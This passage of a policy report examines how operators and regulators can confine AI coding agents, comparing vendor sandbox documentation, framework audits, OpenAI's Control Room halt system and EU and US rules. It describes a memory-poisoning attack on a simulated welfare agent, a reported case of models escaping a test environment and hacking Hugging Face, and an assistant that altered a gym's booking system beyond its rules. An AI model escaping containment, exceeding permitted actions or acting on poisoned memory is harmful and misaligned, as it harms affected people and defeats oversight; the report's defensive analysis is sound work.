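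**Endpoints.** Anthropic lists the hosts Claude Code needs and the purpose of each, while OpenAI's list covers ChatGPT as a whole. Cursor's *Terminal* lists many domains that sandboxed commands can reach by default once they have network access, including `github.com` and everything under `googleapis.com`. This is not a list of the servers that Cursor itself needs.

Claude Code gets a "yes" for failing closed because an operator can change its default, whereas Codex can still fall back to a weaker sandbox on Windows or run without an organisation's requirements. When a Linux kernel doesn't meet Cursor's needs, Cursor asks for approval before it runs commands, so a tired user can still approve a dangerous one. A June copy of Cursor's manual (Tech Dev Notes, 2026) describes a newer mode in which commands that can't run in the sandbox go to a classifier that may allow them.

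Codex can export logs of events to the operator's own server. Anthropic offers transcripts of Claude Code sessions, except those that run the model on another company's cloud. Cursor's two manuals cover its sandbox, and the company may well describe its logs elsewhere.

Claude Code and Codex have the same totals, with two "yes" answers, three "partly", one "no" and one "not documented". But they suit different operators. Codex's movable state is an advantage on a server with a read-only disk, while Claude Code's list of hosts helps more behind a strict firewall. A total also gives a missing list the same weight as a sandbox that fails open.

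If only default behaviour counted, Claude Code's "yes" for failing closed and Codex's "yes" for logs would both become "no". The documents also differ in age, and Codex may have changed since May. Above all, a buyer would still have to test each product, because its documentation is the vendor's own description.

None of the seven questions covers who can loosen the limits later. Cursor combines the lists of writable folders from the user, the project and the administrator, so a project can add folders. Since version 2.5, an administrator's list of network destinations has replaced everyone else's in all of an organisation's sandboxed sessions. A buyer whose developers open strangers' projects should ask whether a project can add writable folders, as well as who controls network destinations.

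### What an audit of three agent frameworks found

Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Containment Gap*, audited LangChain, AutoGPT and OpenAI's Agents SDK, three popular toolkits for building agents. They looked for six protections:

- a policy check between the model's plan and its execution
- limits on which tools each session can use
- validation of anything the agent writes to its memory
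- security checks wherever data passes between parts of the system
- authenticated messages between agents
- automatic monitoring for unusual behaviour

Two raters scored every combination of toolkit and protection, using official documentation, source code and published security studies. They agreed well (kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and a third rater helped settle their differences. None of the 18 combinations had the protection on by default. Ten had something a developer could configure, and eight had nothing.

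The scores show whether a mechanism exists, not how well it works. They can also be harsh on products that lack the feature being tested. OpenAI's toolkit failed on memory because it has no memory layer of its own, so it got the same mark as AutoGPT, which stores memories without checking them. A buyer would want to tell these two cases apart.

The researchers also tested what can happen when a protection is missing. They built a simulated agent that decided welfare claims and put one false policy note into its memory. The agent then wrongly denied every eligible applicant from the region named in the note. In a harder version with Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongful denials in that region rose from none to 75%, but an official who watched only overall accuracy could easily have missed the problem, because it fell only from 100% to 92.5%.

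A container would not have prevented this, because the agent never needed to leave it. Even a product with seven "yes" answers could make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues ask whether a toolkit restrains its own agent, whereas containability means that an operator can restrain the whole product. A buyer of an agent that makes decisions about people needs to know both. The researchers suggest using their matrix in conformity assessments, the formal checks that a product meets legal requirements. It could be a useful starting point, but an assessor would also have to test whether each protection works.

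### What a comparison of four vendors found

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) covers a broader set of controls. It rates 20 ways of governing AI systems while they run, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon dated 22 May 2026. Ansari assigned all the ratings. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one point on the other two. The resulting kappa was 0.74, or 0.53 with no credit for near misses, but Ansari warns against reading much into so small a sample.

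Sandboxing received the highest rating for readiness, which requires only that at least one major provider has the underlying technology in commercial use. Ansari found that only OpenAI clearly supplies the sandbox itself. Its developer toolkit includes an isolated environment with its own files, shell and installed packages. Ansari concludes that the other three vendors mostly tell customers how to build their own. That may be slightly unfair to Google, since the study also lists Google's usage limits for a code-execution sandbox.

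These findings cover services for developers who build agents, not Anthropic's finished products. Claude Code, which is a finished product, has a sandbox. Anthropic's separate shell tool for developers comes as a description of the tool, which customers connect to their own environment for running commands.

Ansari treats OpenAI's ready-made sandbox as the strongest evidence for this control, and it is probably the better product for a small team without security staff. An operator with its own rules might prefer Anthropic's arrangement, which has no vendor sandbox to fit inside the operator's container. A product can therefore score high on built-in protection but be harder for an operator to contain.

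### Objections to a requirement

The two protections that Hossain and colleagues tested each added less than 0.2 milliseconds to a call, so checks need not slow an agent noticeably. Engineering is the larger burden, though they expect a policy check that developers can't leave out to take only moderate work. For containability, listing the hosts and system calls an agent uses should take the least work, because a vendor can trace its own program and update the lists with each release. Separating settings from data that changes would be harder, because it would disrupt existing users and add-ons.

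**Lost usefulness.** Strict limits can make an agent much less useful, as NVIDIA found with its read-only home directory. Hossain and colleagues accept that a fixed list of approved tools may not suit multi-agent systems whose needs keep changing. But a vendor can make a product that is able to run under strict limits without imposing them on everyone, so developers on their own laptops could carry on as before. The vendor could tell stricter operators which features stop working under each limit, as Anthropic already does for many of the hosts that Claude Code contacts.

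ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned NIST not to assume that every company has the resources of a large cloud company. Wallsten and Lam agree that compliance costs fall harder on small firms. They are less worried that large companies will write the rules to suit themselves, because the comments came from firms in many parts of the market.

A small vendor can answer seven questions, but it might not be able to pay an outside auditor to certify every release. Small operators would benefit from the requirement because they are the least able to work out an agent's system calls themselves. A reasonable compromise would be to ask every vendor for the lists, and to ask for a demonstration only when the agent will handle sensitive systems.

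Many trade associations told NIST that they wanted voluntary guidance. Voluntary guidance may protect small firms less than it appears to. Wallsten and Lam point out that courts can treat a published standard as the measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers can adopt it too.

**Freezing one design.** Wallsten and Lam worry more about a standard that favours one architecture, because every other firm then has to build to it. Their warning covers any mandatory enforcement layer. Researchers are still far from agreeing on a design. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) has six constraints of its own, under which a system checks each action before and after the agent takes it. The paper leaves prototypes and tests against attackers to future work, so writing that design into a rule would be premature.

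A requirement can avoid much of this problem by specifying that the agent must finish a task under stated limits and letting the vendor decide how. The seven questions still suit some products better than others. User IDs and system calls matter for a program on the operator's Linux server, but they matter little for an agent in the vendor's cloud, where the operator can't set limits based on them.

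Vendors can fairly argue that they understand their own products best. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, can protect the agent's settings in a way that a container can't. OpenAI also fixed several faults in Codex's Linux sandbox within weeks, probably faster than any standards body could have revised a rule.

A vendor doesn't know which of a customer's machines hold medical records, or which account can change the payroll. So the operator has to decide what the agent may reach, and often needs the vendor's knowledge to enforce that decision. The vendor's expertise is a good reason for it to publish what its product needs, but it doesn't justify the operator doing without an outer boundary.

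### OpenAI's halt for its own research

In November 2026, OpenAI described a way of stopping its own research models that goes well beyond what it documents for Codex customers. The company had tightened its controls after an incident in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services.

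OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks every research job using a model and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. A cache in the permission check causes the delay, which OpenAI is trying to shorten.

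The system fails closed. If Control Room breaks down, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the model software refuses all requests that depend on it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. Training takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can do this because it controls the model, the monitors and the research machines. A customer whose agent depends on the vendor's servers can't cut the agent off from the internet in the same way.

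The off-switches that Ansari found in vendors' public documentation are mostly for the vendor's use. Anthropic can slow, suspend or end a customer's access for breaking its rules, and OpenAI gives notice before it retires a model. These powers may protect the public, but they don't help a customer who needs to stop one misbehaving agent immediately.

Customers can build their own off switch. If they revoke the agent's key or block the model service at the firewall, the agent can't choose new actions. A script it has already started will keep running, so the operator also needs a way to stop the container or virtual machine. These controls work best when the agent can't access them and an administrator knows which agents the organisation is running and where.

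Failing closed could also do more damage in a customer product. If Control Room stops a research job by mistake, OpenAI loses some time and computing power, but a breakdown in a similar system for customers could halt work at thousands of companies. That may be why Codex carries on when it can't obtain an organisation's requirements. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its customer-facing service is more centralised and has its own way to take a deployment offline. But taking a whole deployment offline is a blunt response to trouble with one customer's agent.

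Customers don't all need agents to respond the same way when the central check fails. A hospital that runs agents overnight might prefer them to stop, while a software company might accept the risk of letting them continue so its developers can keep working. A vendor could let each customer choose between the two, and state how long a stop takes.

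## What standards bodies and regulators ask for

Official bodies ask a lot of the organisations that run agents, but they ask vendors for very little that would make agents easier to confine. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cybersecurity agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, comes closest to requiring that agents be confinable. It makes a non-binding suggestion that developers check whether their applications can follow its advice on secure deployment. The binding rules are European, and most won't apply until December 2027 or later.

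The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | Binding? | Vendor's part | Operator's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's planned guidelines on agent security | Developers and operators | No | Undecided | Undecided |
| NIST's planned control overlays | Developers and operators | Not in themselves | One overlay for developers | Two overlays for agents |
| Joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies | Developers, vendors and operators | No | Build in containment and safe defaults | Isolate the agent and limit its rights |
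| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers that sell in the EU | Yes, mostly from 11 December 2027 | Secure default settings, logging, fewer points of attack | None directly |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers | Yes, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Make human oversight possible | Carry out the oversight |

### NIST's plans for agents

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared in the US government's official journal on 8 January, with answers due by 9 March. One of its five groups of questions covered ways to limit, modify and monitor the environment an agent runs in. NIST (2026) said in its announcement that the answers would inform voluntary guidelines and its own research on agent security.

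In February NIST launched a wider programme, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research into how agents can prove their identity. It gives confinement much less attention, though it includes security evaluations, still in development, that are partly meant for "consumer comparison." An evaluation that ran each product in the same locked-down container would give buyers independent results to compare with the vendors' own documentation, but NIST's description doesn't mention one.

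The planned overlays could have more practical effect. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies have to use, and an overlay selects and adapts controls from it for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five overlays, including one for single agents, one for groups of agents and one for developers. The project published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. In October 2026 the agent overlays were still only proposals, and the predictive AI outline was the only one available. The project was renamed that month because an executive order had told federal departments to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Earlier documents use the old name, COSAiS.

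The separate overlay for developers is a natural place for NIST to cover the vendor's share of the work, such as listing the hosts and system calls a product needs. If NIST finished only the agent overlays, federal agencies could end up with restrictions that some products can't run under.

### What the filings said about sandboxing

Wallsten and Lam report that the organisations that answered NIST most often recommended combining isolation or sandboxing with least privilege (giving a program only the access its task needs) and controls that act while the agent runs. Booz Allen, Autodesk, Palo Alto Networks, Red Hat and Splunk were among those in favour. The most common position overall, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Any official wording on sandboxes is therefore quite likely to come in an overlay on an existing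 framework.

Agreement that agents need a sandbox leaves open who has to make it work. Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, come closest to an answer in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*. They point out that two agents built on the same model can carry very different risks, depending on how an organisation deploys them. They list isolation among ten factors behind this difference, because it determines how far the damage spreads once someone has compromised an agent.

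Much of that is the operator's job, but Hayum and colleagues want developers to do more of it in advance. If security takes manual effort, they write, "most users will not do it." They are discussing rules for handling data, and they make a similar point about when an agent should stop for approval. The same reasoning applies at least as well to a sandbox that someone has to find and switch on.

NIST also asked what documentation from upstream developers would help the companies that build on their work. In answer, Hayum and colleagues propose a cryptographic signature that ties an agent to its developer, model and harness, rather than documentation of state files, network hosts and system calls. The signature would help another system decide whether to trust the agent, but it wouldn't help an operator get the agent running in a container.

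One suggestion is that NIST explore a voluntary minimum period, perhaps 30 days, for keeping records of how agents behave, which would help after an incident. The records would cover metadata, with tight limits on who could see it. Many business customers currently prefer vendors to store nothing, for good reasons of privacy and commercial secrecy, but that leaves investigators less to examine.

Interest in official guidelines extended beyond industry. In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) welcomed NIST's plan on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI.

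### What six agencies advise

The joint guidance came out at the start of May. CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, told organisations to "read and implement" it, and NSA (2026) encouraged them to adopt its measures, but neither announcement makes it compulsory.

Each part of the guidance lists its intended readers. The advice on design is mainly for developers, the advice on development is for developers and vendors, and the advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators. Vendors are in both of the last two groups, presumably because many of them also run agents for their customers.

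The agencies want developers and vendors to build "fail-safe defaults and containment mechanisms" into the product, so that unexpected behaviour does limited damage. They also want people to be able to interrupt an agent while it works, agents to keep thorough logs by default, and developers to provide a way to return to an earlier version that behaved well. They say that agents must not be able to change their own privileges.

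This puts a duty on the vendor to contain its agent, though only a voluntary one. But a vendor could meet it with its own sandbox, which might still fail to start in a customer's container.

The agencies tell operators to isolate agents, keep high-risk agents apart from the rest, and run all agents where they can't write to their own logs. An agent should start with limited access, for example in a sandbox, and get more only as the operator learns how it behaves. The agencies also say a person should approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as sending outbound network traffic.

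In their broadest advice, standards bodies and regulators say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. This is stricter than common practice, and it is hard to reconcile with running a coding agent unconfined under a developer's own account.

The agencies come closest to asking for containability in the introduction to their deployment advice, which says developers may want to read that section "to ensure their agentic AI applications can implement these best practices." A developer who took this seriously would test the product in an isolated environment, with few rights and no access to its own logs. That would answer several of the seven questions a buyer might ask. But "may want to" is very weak advice, and the agencies don't describe a test.

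The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer uncertain situations to a person. They also recommend "graceful degradation", in which an agent keeps some of its functions when others fail. They don't say which recommendation applies when the sandbox can't start. In some of these cases, Claude Code runs commands without its sandbox by default, and a vendor could describe that as graceful degradation. On a cautious reading, an agent may continue after losing a feature but should stop if it loses a protection.

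The advice on approvals is also open to interpretation. The agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs a person's approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic designed the classifier, but the classifier evaluates each action. The agencies also suggest using a second agent to check tasks against policy, so they don't object to AI reviewers in general. To follow the advice closely, an operator could keep a fixed list of actions that always need a person's approval.

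In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed ways to interrupt or halt an agent among the controls organisations may need. Its May publication, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), includes an appendix of security questions for AI vendors. A public body could easily adapt the list and add a few questions about containment.

In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. A container around the assistant would probably not have helped, because it did the damage in a system it could legitimately use. The joint guidance has little for outside businesses like the gym, which was neither the vendor nor the operator.

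### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) puts its duties on the manufacturer, which for an agent is normally the vendor. It covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that people can be expected to connect to a device or network. It should therefore cover most coding agents that run on a customer's machine.

The Act can apply even to free software, because offering it as a platform for selling other services can count as commercial activity. Codex's command-line version is open source but normally connects to OpenAI's paid services, so it presumably counts. An open-source agent that earns its makers nothing would avoid most of the duties, as would a tool that a public body wrote purely for its own use.

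The Act also covers a manufacturer's own remote services if the product can't perform one of its functions without them. The model service behind an agent seems to fit that description well. This is less clear when the operator gets the model through another company's cloud, because the Act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. If an agent runs entirely on the vendor's servers, NIS2, a separate EU directive on network security, is likely to matter more.

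From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will have to supply products with "a secure by default configuration", unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. Where their risk assessment makes it relevant, they must also:

- limit the ways an attacker could reach the product
- reduce the impact of incidents
- protect settings from changes the user hasn't authorised
- record relevant internal activity, while letting the user opt out
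- let users permanently remove all their data and settings

Several of these duties relate to problems that operators already have. An agent that can rewrite its own permission settings could breach the duty to protect configuration. A product whose cleanup command leaves behind a diagnostic file full of credentials seems to conflict with the duty on removing data. The opt-out from logging could cause problems if a developer uses it on a machine where the employer needs a record, and the Act doesn't specify whether the developer or the employer is "the user".

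It is harder to predict how an authority would treat a sandbox that is off by default, as Claude Code's is. Anthropic could argue that permission rules and a classifier already make the default configuration secure, and that the sandbox is an extra. A regulator could reply that Anthropic recommends an isolation boundary for unattended work. The Act sets broad objectives and leaves the technical detail to standards, so the answer will probably depend on those standards.

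None of the Act's essential requirements obliges a manufacturer to make its product work within limits that a customer sets. The documentation duties help a little, because manufacturers have to describe the security environment they provide and any foreseeable circumstances that could create significant risks. A warning that the sandbox may not start in a container would fit there. Manufacturers also have to list the product's software components, but the list covers components such as libraries, not the hosts or system calls an operator needs to know, and manufacturers don't have to share it with users.

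The Act is stricter about the tools an operator uses to confine an agent than about the agent itself. Its list of important products, which need a more demanding assessment before sale, includes hypervisors, firewalls, operating systems, browsers, password managers and some container software. Coding agents are not on the list, so a vendor can generally assess its own agent and declare that it complies. Including a listed component doesn't by itself put the whole product on the list. Stricter assessment of confinement tools makes some sense, since many products depend on them, but it doesn't help an operator whose agent won't run inside them. The European Commission can add categories to the list later.

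The Act also bars EU countries from adding their own cybersecurity requirements as a condition of sale in matters it covers. So a national regulator that wanted every agent to pass a containment test would probably have to persuade the EU to require one.

Any public or private organisation can set stricter requirements for the products it buys or uses for its own purposes, though a government's requirements must be necessary and proportionate. A health service could insist that an agent run with a read-only home directory and connect only to a short list of network destinations, even though its government couldn't keep agents that don't meet those requirements off the market.

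### The AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed, and deployers, who use them. These correspond roughly to vendors and operators. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Act applies to providers that put systems on the EU market wherever they are based, so it covers American vendors that do so.

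Its main rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, many of which are for sensitive uses such as hiring, education, credit and public benefits. A coding agent that does ordinary software work wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but one that decided welfare claims normally would, like the simulated agent in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in other products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

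Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and suspend its use if they find a serious risk.

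The AI Act's human oversight requirement is closer to containability than anything in the Cyber Resilience Act, because the vendor has to leave the operator with a real ability to intervene. But it relies heavily on a person noticing the problem. Providers must help overseers stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, though awareness alone may not achieve much, given how few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command.

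A company can also take on the provider's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25 of the 2024 text, a deployer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its new provider. An employer that set a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants would then be responsible for the design of a product it can't change. The original vendor would have to supply information and reasonable technical access unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which gives vendors an incentive to put that exclusion in their terms.

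### Controls that the rules take for granted

Much of the official advice assumes that the operator can access the part of the product that the advice concerns. The examples below compare those assumptions with what operators of existing agents may find. The AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems.

| What the rules expect | Source | What the operator may find |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't change its own privileges | Joint guidance | Without the inner sandbox, commands in the same container can edit the agent's settings |
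| The agent can't write to its logs | Joint guidance | Claude Code writes its local transcripts to its own state folder |
| Monitoring covers the agent's reasoning | Joint guidance | Anthropic's exported transcripts leave the model's reasoning out |
| The deployer keeps the system's logs | AI Act | Anthropic's exported transcripts don't cover sessions that run the model on another company's cloud |
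| A person can bring the system to a safe halt | AI Act | Cutting off the model leaves any script the agent has started still running |

An operator can deal with some of these alone, by exporting logs to another machine or stopping the whole container, but others need the vendor's help. The joint guidance tells operators and vendors to make agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code, and to reauthenticate them before every privileged action. An operator can require such proofs at a gateway in front of its own services, but can't make a closed product supply them.

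The AI Act requires deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only if the logs are under their control. A deployer with no access to the vendor's logs might therefore comply and still have nothing to show an investigator. Providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging, which should close most of this gap for products designed as high-risk from the start. The gap is more likely to remain when a company adapts a general-purpose agent.

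### What a regulator could do today

Suppose a popular coding agent starts destroying customers' files in several EU countries in December 2026, and the authorities want to restrict it while the vendor looks for the cause. They could act against the vendor or the operators, or restrict sales of the product, but the laws written for these situations are only partly in force.

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, so an authority might hear of a problem early. But a vendor may not see a security incident when an agent deletes files using access its user gave it. According to Wallsten and Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing US definitions don't fit harm by an authorised agent. Even after a report, authorities can't use the Act to make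 a vendor change an unsafe default until December 2027, when that duty starts.

The European Commission has a stronger power under the AI Act's 2024 text. Since August 2026 it has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw the model, and to fine a provider that doesn't comply. Restricting or withdrawing a model would affect every product built on it, including those whose harness worked properly, so this power seems poorly suited to a fault in one agent.

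Authorities have more immediate options with operators. Under NIS2, they can give binding instructions to essential organisations such as energy companies and hospitals. A data protection authority can limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, whatever software the company uses. In the US, CISA can order federal civilian agencies to disconnect a product, as it did with Ivanti's remote-access software in 2024, but these orders don't bind private companies.

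Each of these applies only to operators in the field that its authority oversees, so a small software firm that handles little personal data might not fall under any of them.

Once the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, authorities will be able to have a dangerous product withdrawn from the market or recalled. Withdrawing ordinary software does little about copies that people have already installed, but agents usually depend on the vendor's model service, so the vendor could disable every copy at once by refusing the agent's requests. That would protect careless operators quickly, but it would also cut off those who had confined the agent properly and suffered no harm.

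In many cases an order narrower than a ban would be better. An authority might let hospitals keep using the agent if it ran without patient records and connected only to the model service. The hospitals could comply only if the product worked under those limits and its vendor had published the hosts the product needs to reach. If tighter network access stopped the agent from working, the authority would have to choose between banning it and leaving it as it was.
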